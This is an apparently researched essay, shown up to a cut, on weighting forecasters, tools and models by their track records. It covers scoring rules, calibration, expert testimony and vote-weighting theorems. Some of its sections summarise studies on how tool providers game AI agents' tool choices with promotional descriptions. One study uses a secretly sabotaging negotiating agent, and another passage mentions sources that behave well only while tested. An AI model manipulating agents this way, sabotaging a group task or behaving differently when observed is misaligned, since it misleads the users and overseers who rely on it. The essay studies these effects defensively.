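# Weighting sources by their results rather than their claims

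## What does it mean to weight a source by its results?

Weighting sources by their results means deciding how much to rely on each one by looking at how its earlier output turned out. A source is anything whose output someone relies on, whether a person, an organisation, a tool, a dataset or a model. Its weight is a number that determines how much it counts in a combined answer, or how often people consult it. The obvious alternative is to weight sources by what they claim about their own skill, confidence or aims. Meteorologists came to the problem because they needed a fair way to score forecasts, and philosophers because they wanted to know how a layperson can rationally choose between experts who disagree.

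An analyst at an importing firm has to judge on Monday whether a container will clear customs by Friday. A colleague puts the chance at 90% and says he would bet on it. A software tool, which its vendor advertises as 95% accurate, returns 70%. A language model returns 50%, along with an assurance that its only purpose is to give her an objective estimate. The three estimates disagree, but each comes with a favourable claim about its source, so the claims give her very little help in choosing between them.

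### What results can reveal about a claim

The brochure's 95% is a claim about skill, meaning how well the tool does over many cases, so the tool's results are direct evidence for or against it. If the tool gets three of the next ten containers wrong, the analyst has reasonable grounds for doubt, since a tool with a true 95% hit rate and independent errors would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Her port might also differ from the ones where the vendor tested the tool, in which case the figure would be accurate for those ports but no use at hers.

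The colleague's 90% expresses his confidence in one particular answer. A single outcome cannot refute it, because 90% leaves room for the container to be late. Each event either happens or doesn't, so Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, distinguishes a prediction of 0.6 from one of 0.9 by counts. We expect roughly 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 to occur, and roughly 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9. So the analyst can hardly test her colleague's confidence until she has many of his 90% answers to check.

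Results help least in judging the language model's assurance, because it is about aims. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes a mechanic who fits new brake pads. If the pads work well, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. An overcautious mechanic, or a dishonest one who wanted the fee, would leave her with the same working brakes.

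A pattern over many results can raise a suspicion about a source's aims but can't settle it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Even without knowing the cause, a reader can use that gap to decide how far to rely on company-sponsored work. Deliberate spin could produce the gap, but so could interests that bias the judgement of sincere people, an effect Goldman points out in general. The gap would also appear if companies mostly sponsored studies of drugs they already expected to do well.

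For many purposes, the analyst doesn't need to know why a source is right or wrong. If its answers keep turning out badly, she should rely on it less. Motive matters when circumstances change, because a person who was accurate when it was in their interest may stop being accurate when it no longer is.

### From consulting to updating

The analyst's week makes up one turn of a cycle, and the main difficulties of the method enter at different steps of it.

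1. Consult. She asks all three sources. Any source she leaves out gives her no result to learn from.
2. Combine. Lacking any records, she gives each source a weight of one third, and the weighted average of 90%, 70% and 50% comes to 70%.
3. Act. At 70% she decides against paying for a backup delivery. Had she instead rung the customs broker and hurried the container through, she would have changed the very outcome by which she meant to judge the forecasts.
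4. Observe. The container clears the following Monday, three days late. She has one result, and in general she will see few, and not a fair sample of them.
5. Score. She gives each source a number for how far off it was. A vendor who learns how she computes that number can start working on the number, which is where Goodhart's law comes in: the tendency of a measure to stop tracking quality once people select or reward by it.
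6. Attribute. It turns out that there was a strike at the port. She has to decide how much of the miss belongs to the forecasts and how much to the strike, and outcomes with many causes make that division hard.
7. Update. She turns the scores into new weights by some formula. Those weights decide whom she consults next and how far she follows them, so they also shape the data from which she will learn later weights.

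Under the squared loss explained below, the colleague's 90% gets a loss of 0.81, the tool's 70% gets 0.49 and the language model's 50% gets 0.25. The language model has the lowest loss that week, with an answer that someone with no information might have given. If the container had cleared on Friday, the losses would have been 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, and the ranking would have reversed. An analyst who reweights heavily after one container is mostly responding to luck. More data does not automatically fix this. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a scientific community in which everybody can see everybody's correctly marked record, and early luck still draws the community towards the wrong people.

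### Loss and proper scoring rules

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output was once the outcome is known, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A source that gave the event a probability of *q* has a squared loss of (*q* − *y*)². The average of these losses over many forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau.

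Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about scoring schemes that tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". Forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, so Brier wanted a score under which the way to score well is to forecast the weather as well as they can. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the forecast they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

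Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. The table shows the loss she should expect, given that belief, for each of four possible forecasts. The last column uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which seems as reasonable as the squared difference but is not a proper scoring rule.

| She says | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
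| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected squared loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. She minimises her expected squared loss by saying what she thinks. With absolute loss, she would do best by pretending to be certain, so an organisation that weighted its sources that way would reward them for exaggerating.

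In the squared column, the expected loss for a forecaster who believes *p* and says *q* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is the loss added by saying something other than *p*. The first term depends on the question, and honesty doesn't reduce it. Even a forecaster who knows the true chance and reports it loses 0.21 on average when that chance is 70%, and 0.25 when it is 50%. So the average losses of two sources that answered different questions aren't comparable. Huang mentions the top scientist who only takes on extremely difficult problems and ends up with a worse record than less able colleagues.

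Brier illustrated his score with ten actual rain forecasts. He summed the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores are double those above and the worst possible score is 2. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts contained information about which occasions would be wet. When the Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental forecasts, some people objected. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how little ability forecasters had to predict rain with much certainty.

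### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe, but those beliefs may still be poor. A popular test of their quality is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated source gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Calibration is a weaker test than it sounds. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half of all days. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a worse score of 0.25, and the second's forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be dry.

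They differ in how they sort the days. All the days with the same forecast go into one bin. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and the actual frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement score is the average variance inside the bins, so it is low when the days in each bin turned out alike. The Brier score is the sum of the two. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces this split to work by Sanders in 1963.

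Another forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Her percentages are wrong, giving her a calibration score of 0.0625, but she separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so her refinement score is 0. Her total loss is a quarter of that of the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. The analyst should much prefer her, and can also correct her forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that, in general, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score by the full calibration score in the long run. No comparable correction exists for someone who says 50% every day, because those forecasts contain no information about which days will be rainy.

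Calibration doesn't require knowledge. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, which seems right for setting weights. The choice of proper scoring rule still matters somewhat. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) contains a proof that a calibrated procedure stays calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. But refinement scores under different rules need not rise and fall together, so two informative sources could swap ranks when the rule changes.

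Calibration is still useful. According to Höltgen, it gives the number of events that will occur without identifying them, which is enough for someone who cares equally about each event. If the analyst is budgeting storage for a hundred containers and one in five is usually late, a source that gives every container a 20% chance of being late is good enough. But that source can't help her decide which container needs a backup truck.

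### How a novice can mark an expert

The procedure assumes that the analyst can assess work she can't do herself, and philosophers have long doubted that people in her position can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a general worry that an enormous number of our beliefs come from what others tell us, yet their word alone does not seem enough to justify believing them. The problem is harder with experts, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

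Goldman's paper is an attempt to resist that conclusion. He considers a novice who faces two putative experts with incompatible views and has no usable opinions of her own in the field. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including formal credentials
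- evidence of interests and biases
- the experts' past track records.

Most of these have problems. The novice can't check most of an expert's premises, and an expert may debate smoothly because of practice in debating. Agreement adds evidence only if the other experts are at least partly independent. Goldman uses a short Bayesian argument to show that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to repeat the first expert's view when it is wrong as when it is right. This holds however many people repeat the view. If the analyst's colleague took his 90% from another forecaster's dashboard, she has only one opinion from the two of them. Credentials rest on the judgement of other experts, whom the novice must also find a reason to trust. Evidence of bias is often easier to find, but it doesn't help much when both sides have something to gain.

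Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Checking an expert's past answers seems to require the expertise the novice lacks, but he argues that whether a statement is esoteric (beyond the novice's power to check) depends on when she considers it. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On the day itself, anyone outside there will know. Similarly, a car owner may have no idea which treatment will fix the engine but can still tell when it runs again. If someone keeps making statements that novices can't check at the time, and the statements keep turning out true, novices can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even without learning what it is.

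Luck is unlikely to explain a good track record when the questions have many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. A few verified experts can also support trust in many others, since the novice then has some reason to rely on the people they train or vouch for. This is a second reason to give track records a special place, because they can provide the support that credentials and agreement lack. Goldman acknowledges that novices can't always check these records. A juror, for instance, has no opportunity to look up the records of the expert witnesses.

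Levy accepts that people use criteria like these but denies that they help a novice who is really at a loss. In the disputes that persist, the two sides also disagree about what the results were. He gives the pandemic lockdowns and the 2008 recession as examples. One study linked the recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, while other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy argues that disputes usually don't last when the records are plain enough for novices to read, so novices are least able to judge by results in the disputes where people most want to.

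This seems correct about public controversies, and it limits weighting by results to questions that end in an outcome all parties can interpret the same way. Container arrivals, rain and eclipses qualify, but the effect of a lockdown on public health mostly doesn't. A single source's work can also include both kinds of question. With the brake pads, the customer can easily judge the fitting but has to take the diagnosis on trust.

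## How far do sources' claims differ from their results?

Several experiments suggest that claims don't match results well enough for the analyst to set her weights by them and skip the record-keeping. This matters because claims are available immediately and take almost no effort to collect. In some of the experiments, researchers kept a tool's performance fixed and changed only its description. In another, they asked people how much a tool had helped them and compared the answers with the time their work had taken.

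### Tools that advertise themselves

A language-model agent is a language model that can use outside tools, for example to look up a forecast or send an email. When several tools fit a request, the agent typically chooses based on their names, descriptions and required inputs. The tools' providers write this information, and the agent usually has no record of how often each tool has worked.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took requests that a model could answer with one tool and added a copy of that tool that worked identically but had an edited description. Models tend to favour whichever tool is listed first, so the researchers ran every case in both orders. One edit described the copy as "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to call it whenever possible. With this edit, GPT-4.1 used the copy correctly in 78.3%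 of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio was slightly higher for the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, and combining several edits raised it above 11 to 1 for both models.

Some of the edits to the tool descriptions would be mildly informative if they were true. GPT-4.1 used a tool described as "actively maintained" about four times as often as an identical tool without that phrase. It also used tools more often when their descriptions said they came from Google or had 100,000 users. Famous names and user counts hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B's choices. But any provider can add these phrases, and here the tools did not differ in quality.

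In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a provider could increase an agent's use of its service over real competitors. For each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, they gave the agent five suitable services, so an even split would have given each service 20% of the calls. A language model then rewrote one service's name and description over ten rounds, using how often the agent picked it as feedback. With DeepSeek as the agent, the best versions raised the average share from 20.2% to 81.6%. With five other models, the average share reached between 34.0% and 73.6%.

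A fixed boastful ending, including the claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, gave the provider an average share of about 65% across the six models, compared with about 56% for ten rounds of automated rewriting.

These two studies don't establish whether the agents were responding to empty praise or to what looked like information. They also don't show that anyone was worse off, since a user loses nothing when an agent picks one of two identical tools. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) addresses both points. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of tools. Some descriptions contained up to four kinds of praise, with no numbers and nothing about capabilities. Others contained a checkable specification, such as a weather forecast's grid resolution of 9 km. All four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for nano and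 43 for mini. The checkable specification raised the share by 28 points for nano, about as much as a single superlative like "world-class" (31 points).

Wang then attached the praise to tools that couldn't do the user's task. Praise never led either model to pick a tool that didn't cover the region or language the user needed, but it did make both more likely to pick a tool whose numerical limit was too small, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file. It raised nano's picks of these tools from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

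The main results are provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. Wang fixed the main analysis in advance, but separated the numerical limits from the others only after seeing the data. In an earlier exploratory experiment, all five models favoured the sales-heavy description, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it least. More capable models might resist it better, but the preregistered studies included only the two small ones.

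Wang also uses a simple game-theoretic model to explain why providers would keep praising their tools. If praise attracts calls, each provider gains by adding it, whatever the others do. Once they have all added it, their shares of calls return to where they started, though every provider has gone to the trouble of writing it. Praise then can't help an agent tell good tools from bad, because both come with the same praise.

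### Developers' estimates of their own speed

A randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives a reason to doubt users' judgements of whether a tool helps them, even though users usually lack a provider's obvious motive to exaggerate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

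| Who estimated it | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers, forecast before each task | 24% shorter |
| Developers, estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| The trial's measurement | 19% longer |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI, and afterwards estimated that they had needed about 80. The trial's estimate is 119 minutes. Its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, but even the low end is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

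The trial measured the slowdown using the developers' own time logs, so they had recorded the data that contradicted their claims. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't tell how long a task would have taken the other way. The slowdown only appears when someone compares many tasks done with AI to many done without it, which people don't ordinarily do while working.

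The experts predicted a large speedup where the trial found a slowdown, even though they could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Their payment depended on squared error but couldn't fall below zero. Becker and colleagues note that this cut-off makes the scoring rule improper, but it is hard to see how that could explain the gap between forecast and result.

The developers still predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, though they were wrong about whether the tool shortened them. The correlation between forecast and actual task times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. A manager could sensibly use these forecasts to plan the week but ignore them when deciding whether to pay for the tool. The weight given to a claim should therefore depend on the question as well as the person.

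The 19% slowdown, measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code unusually well, is out of date. METR (2026) judged that late-2025 tools probably sped developers up, although selection effects make the size of the speedup unclear. The trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work, even after many hours of using it.

### Stated and observed accuracy

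Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied what people do when they have both a claim about a model's accuracy and a short record of its results. They recruited 1,994 people online to predict, for forty speed dates, whether one participant would want to see the other again. Each person made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some people that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions and, after twenty dates, learned that the model had been right on 80% of them.

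Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had heard that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it explained only about 1.4%.

In a second experiment, people heard that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate. After people saw the model get only 55% right, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the claim. When people saw it get everything right, the higher claim still made them follow the model more. A third experiment used a wider gap, 50% against 90%, and the claim had an effect even after a poor record. Observed accuracy also affected trust there, whichever claim people had heard.

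The subjects may have been right to keep giving the claims some weight. Yin and colleagues obtained the stated figures from tests on 500 people's dating decisions, while the subjects had only twenty results of their own. If the new cases resemble those in the larger test, that test deserves more weight. Users often can't tell whether they do, which is a better reason to be cautious about a stated accuracy than the fact that someone else measured it.

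### Records that go unused

A language model may ignore a source's track record even when shown it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model two other models' answers to a question, along with these peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was right on all six questions and the other was wrong on all six. The researchers trained two small models to give correct final answers in this set-up. When the peers also showed their reasoning, the trained models got between 84% and 87% of maths and coding problems right, which made it look as if they had learned whom to trust.

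The researchers then swapped the peers at test time, so that the historically reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the unreliable one gave a correct answer. A model that relied on the history should have adopted the trusted peer's wrong answer, but accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 points when the peers showed their reasoning, and by between −10.8 and +8.2 points when they gave only answers. The models mostly judged the current answers and learned very little from the record. They also did little independent checking. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50% with the peers' reasoning and below 15% without it.

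Zhou and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a short profile of how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it sees that profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The model writes the profile before it sees the new answers, so a persuasive answer can't influence the profile.

On the coding problems with answers only, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 50.0% to 75.7% without any training. Training the one-stage version gave the same result. Training the two-stage version with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage brought accuracy to 89.2%. The same extra reward lowered the one-stage version to 55.4%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

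A harder test used four peers, three of which gave wrong answers supported by subtly flawed reasoning. The baseline was models that saw the peers' current answers but no history. On 40 difficult science questions, with answers only, the two-stage method raised the small model Qwen 3-4B from 47.5% to 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 90% to 100%, a gain of four questions for Gemini. When all the peers were trying to answer correctly, the method helped less consistently, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 90% to 85% in one comparison. The method seems most useful when some sources are convincingly wrong, which is also when judging by the current answer works worst.

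When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap on models using the two-stage method, accuracy fell sharply, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. That is good evidence that the models were now using the history. It also shows the risk of doing so, since a source with an excellent record can go wrong and mislead those who rely on it.

Even an accurate judgement of the sources may not affect the decision. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate over twenty projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, which started at 0.5 and was updated after every negotiation. In the main setting, by the fifth negotiation, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments.

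For the two models the researchers focused on, just showing the agents trust scores produced no significant rise in agreements. Grok-4.1-Fast needed explicit advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. With that advice, its agreement rate in one setting rose to 68.5%, from 45.5% without trust scores. Some of this rise may have come from the advice itself, because the same advice gave 55.5% with random scores and 49.0% with every score fixed at 0.5. Gemini-2.5-Flash formed more accurate scores than Grok-4.1-Fast, but its agreement rate rose less, by at most 16 points.

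The analyst could easily make the same mistake by keeping a careful spreadsheet of everyone's past forecasts and then going with whichever new forecast sounds best on the day. If she instead uses a formula to calculate weights from the record, and uses those weights to combine the forecasts, the record affects her answer even if she forgets to consult it.

### When claims deserve some weight

None of this helps the analyst with a tool she has never used. If she ignores all claims, she has to treat a tool that its vendor tested on thousands of containers the same as one built last weekend. A reasonable compromise is to use the claim as a starting estimate and let results override it.

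One simple way to combine a vendor's claim with a tool's results is to decide how many observed cases the claim should count as. Suppose the vendor claims an accuracy of *c*, and the claim counts as *n* cases. If the tool then gets *k* of *m* real cases right, its estimated accuracy is (*nc* + *k*) / (*n* + *m*).

If she counts the vendor's 95% as 20 cases, she starts as though she had already seen the tool get 19 out of 20 right. If it then gets 7 of the next 10 containers right, her estimate becomes (19 + 7) / (20 + 10), or about 87%. The table shows how her estimate depends on the weight she gives the claim, for a tool that keeps getting 70% right.

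| Claim of 95% counts as | Before any results | After 7 of 10 right | After 70 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 95% | 78% | 71% |
| 20 cases | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| 100 cases | 95% | 93% | 82.5% |

Choosing *n* is the difficult part. A documented test on recent containers at her own port might be worth nearly as many cases as it included. An unexplained percentage in a brochure might be worth two or three, and "world-class" is worth none. If she sets *n* too high, she will need many bad results to correct the error, as the bottom row shows. One scoring method that Sarker and colleagues tested uses similar arithmetic but ignores claims. It starts every agent with the equivalent of one good observation and one bad one, which produces the initial 0.5.

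The analyst would also be unwise to ignore an announced change. If the vendor replaces the model behind the tool, the old record describes a product she can no longer use. She could count 100 old cases as 10. If the tool was right on 70 of the 100, her estimate stays at 70%, but new results now move it faster. If the new version gets 18 of its first 20 containers right, her estimate rises to 83%, compared with 73% if she had counted the old cases in full.

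The vendor will probably also say that the new version is better. That claim deserves less credit than the news that the tool has changed, because companies with poor records have the most to gain from having their past results set aside. The announcement gives the analyst good reason to be less certain about the tool, but little reason to think more highly of it. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, especially with a source that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

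Claims are also more informative when a poor source would lose by making them. Suppose a vendor charges $1 per forecast and pays the customer $10 whenever the forecast is wrong. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the vendor pays out an average of 50 cents per forecast and keeps 50 cents. If it is right only 70% of the time, the vendor pays out an average of $3 and loses $2. A vendor who knows the tool is poor therefore has a strong reason not to make this offer, but can print "95% accurate" at the same cost as a vendor whose tool is good. Similarly, the analyst learns little from the colleague who says he would bet on his 90% until he puts down some money.

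Checkable claims can help too, particularly when they prevent a failure. An agent that reads about a 5 MB limit doesn't have to discover it by trying to send a 300 MB file. In Wang's experiments with numerical limits, nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials when the descriptions were plain prose without praise. Adding praise to the inadequate tool cut this to 49%. When Wang removed the praise and put the limits in separate, structured fields, the rate was 88%. So the agent could use the facts in a description reasonably well when there was no praise beside them.

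Wang recommends that tool directories show limits in such fields and hide sales text from the agent while it chooses a tool. Someone would still have to verify the entries, which Wang didn't test. A provider who exaggerates a tool's quality may also overstate its limits, for example by entering 500 MB when the limit is 5 MB.

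## How are results turned into weights?

Once the analyst has some scored results, she needs a rule to turn them into weights. Several rules exist, and they differ mainly in what she has to assume about her sources, such as whether their accuracy stays fixed and whether their errors are independent.

### Counting with a prior

The simplest record is a count of right and wrong answers. A tool that got 9 of 10 containers right and one that got 90 of 100 right both have a 90% hit rate, though the second figure is much more trustworthy. A tool that has answered once, correctly, has a 100% hit rate, but one answer is too little evidence to trust that figure.

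The usual remedy is to describe what she knows about a tool's true accuracy *p* with a curve over the values from 0 to 1. If she starts with no idea, the curve is flat, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a tool with accuracy *p*, the chance of getting *k* answers right and *f* wrong in a particular order is *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. By Bayes' rule, the flat curve takes that shape once she has seen those results. The new curve is a Beta distribution with mean (*k* + 1) / (*k* + *f* + 2).

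| Record | Raw hit rate | Estimated accuracy | Standard deviation of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results | none | 50% | 29 points |
| 1 of 1 right | 100% | 67% | 24 points |
| 9 of 10 right | 90% | 83% | 10 points |
| 90 of 100 right | 90% | 89% | 3 points |

The formula that blended a vendor's 95% claim with observed cases is the same rule with a different prior. A uniform prior is equivalent to a claim of 50% that counts as much as two observed cases.

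In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed this arithmetic for rating traders in online markets. A seller with seven good transactions and one bad one gets (7 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.8. A half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts, and a market can give expensive sales more weight so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial ones. The analyst could likewise count a container that arrives on time but with the wrong papers as half good and half bad. She should be more careful about counting an expensive container as five results. That makes the record reflect what she cares about, but it also narrows the curve as though she had five results when she has only one.

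The rule depends on the tool having the same chance of being right each time and on the results being independent. If nine of her ten containers came in on the same ship, she has closer to two independent results than ten.

### Votes from independent sources

She still has to turn each source's estimated accuracy into a weight. Suppose each source answers yes or no to whether a container will clear by Friday. The best weight for a source with accuracy *p* is then ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that it is right. She adds up the weights for yes and for no, and goes with the answer that has the larger total.

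Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published a proof of this in 1982, although the result had appeared earlier in other fields. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, trace it to a 1961 dissertation on making digital systems more reliable.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A source that is right 90% of the time therefore outvotes a 70% source and a 60% source together, because its weight is 2.20 and theirs total about 1.25. To see why, suppose the 90% source says yes and the other two say no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If the true answer is no, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. Yes is therefore 2.6 times as likely as no, or 72% likely. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A source that is right only 30% of the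 time gets a weight of −0.85, because its yes is evidence for no.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state the theorem's two assumptions, that the sources err independently and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. They consider only independence truly restrictive. The second assumption is easy to drop. If 80% of her containers clear on time, the analyst can add ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to the yes side before anyone votes. The rule also works only for yes-or-no answers, so weighting experts who give ranges for unknown quantities requires another method, such as the one Roger Cooke devised for expert panels.

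Weak sources can still be useful under this rule. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two people with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the two best people alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

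Many other weights would produce the same decisions in that group, including one third for each strong member and one ninth for each weak one. The analyst therefore doesn't need weights that are accurate to the second decimal place, as long as they let the right combinations of sources outvote the others.

A small change in one source's accuracy can also change how much influence the others have. With accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best source outvotes the other two combined, so the weighted vote is right 70% of the time and the weaker sources never affect the result. If the 55% source improves to 65%, any two sources can outvote the third. A simple majority is then optimal and is right 71.9% of the time. The 60% source can now affect the result, even though neither its accuracy nor its weight has changed.

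### Putting estimates into the formula

The theorem assumes each source's accuracy is known, but the analyst has only estimates. If she uses raw hit rates, a source that got its first ten answers right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore infinite weight, so no number of imperfect sources can outvote it.

The Beta estimate avoids this. A source that is right ten times out of ten gets an estimate of 11/12, or 92%, and a weight of 2.40. After 100 right out of 100, the weight is 4.62, so a large weight requires a long record.

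Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a cruder rule for very short records, which sets the weight to the hit rate minus one half. The weight can never exceed 0.5, so a source on a lucky streak can't dominate the vote, but the cap also underrates excellent sources. Three sources with 70% hit rates get 0.2 each and together outvote a 99% source, which gets 0.49. With log-odds weights, the 99% source wins by 4.60 to 2.54.

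They point out that no rule is best for every set of accuracies the sources might have, but that an optimal rule exists given a prior over those accuracies. This is a good reason for the analyst to write down a prior even when she isn't sure of it.

### Shared errors

Suppose five of the analyst's colleagues read the same shipping newsletter and repeat what it says. Each is right 70% of the time, because the newsletter is. They all say no, and a separate source that is right 90% of the time says yes. The formula gives the five a total weight of 4.24 against the other source's 2.20, which makes no about 88% likely. But the five are repeating one opinion, which should count once, with a weight of 0.85. The correct probability of no is therefore about 21%.

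Less blatant copying can also do damage. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each right 60% of the time when they think for themselves. If they all did, the majority would almost always be right. Now suppose each member has a 20% chance of copying one leader, who is also right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 60% of the remaining 80% vote correctly, so the correct side gets 48% of the votes and loses. The majority is therefore right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time, however many people join.

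As a remedy, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting the sources into blocs that share errors, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one source with its own accuracy. This gives a good approximation as long as errors in different blocs are nearly unrelated. The newsletter readers would together get one vote with a weight of 0.85.

To find blocs of sources that tend to make the same mistakes, the analyst has to record which cases each source got wrong, not just how many. If one source is right 70% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 12% of cases. If both are wrong on 25%, they probably share information or method, and adding their weights overstates the evidence they provide.

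Dependence between voters can also help. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong each time, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. When all three agree, they must be wrong, so the best rule is to follow the majority when the vote is split and reverse the vote when it is unanimous. No set of positive weights can do that. The example is contrived, but it shows that the best way to combine votes can't be worked out from each voter's accuracy alone.

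Sources also need to be independent if an analyst sets weights by how often they agree with the majority, rather than waiting months for outcomes. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem on marking a true-false exam without an answer key. More accurate people agree with the majority more often, so agreement can serve as a rough measure of accuracy. But the five newsletter readers would always agree with each other, so they would score highly whether or not the newsletter was any good.

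### Multiplicative weights

Another family of rules makes no assumptions about how sources behave, so its guarantee holds even if their accuracy drifts or their errors coincide. This guarantee is weaker than optimality because it only compares the analyst with her best source.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm is an early example. Every source starts with a weight of 1. The analyst follows the side with more weight, and after each outcome she halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

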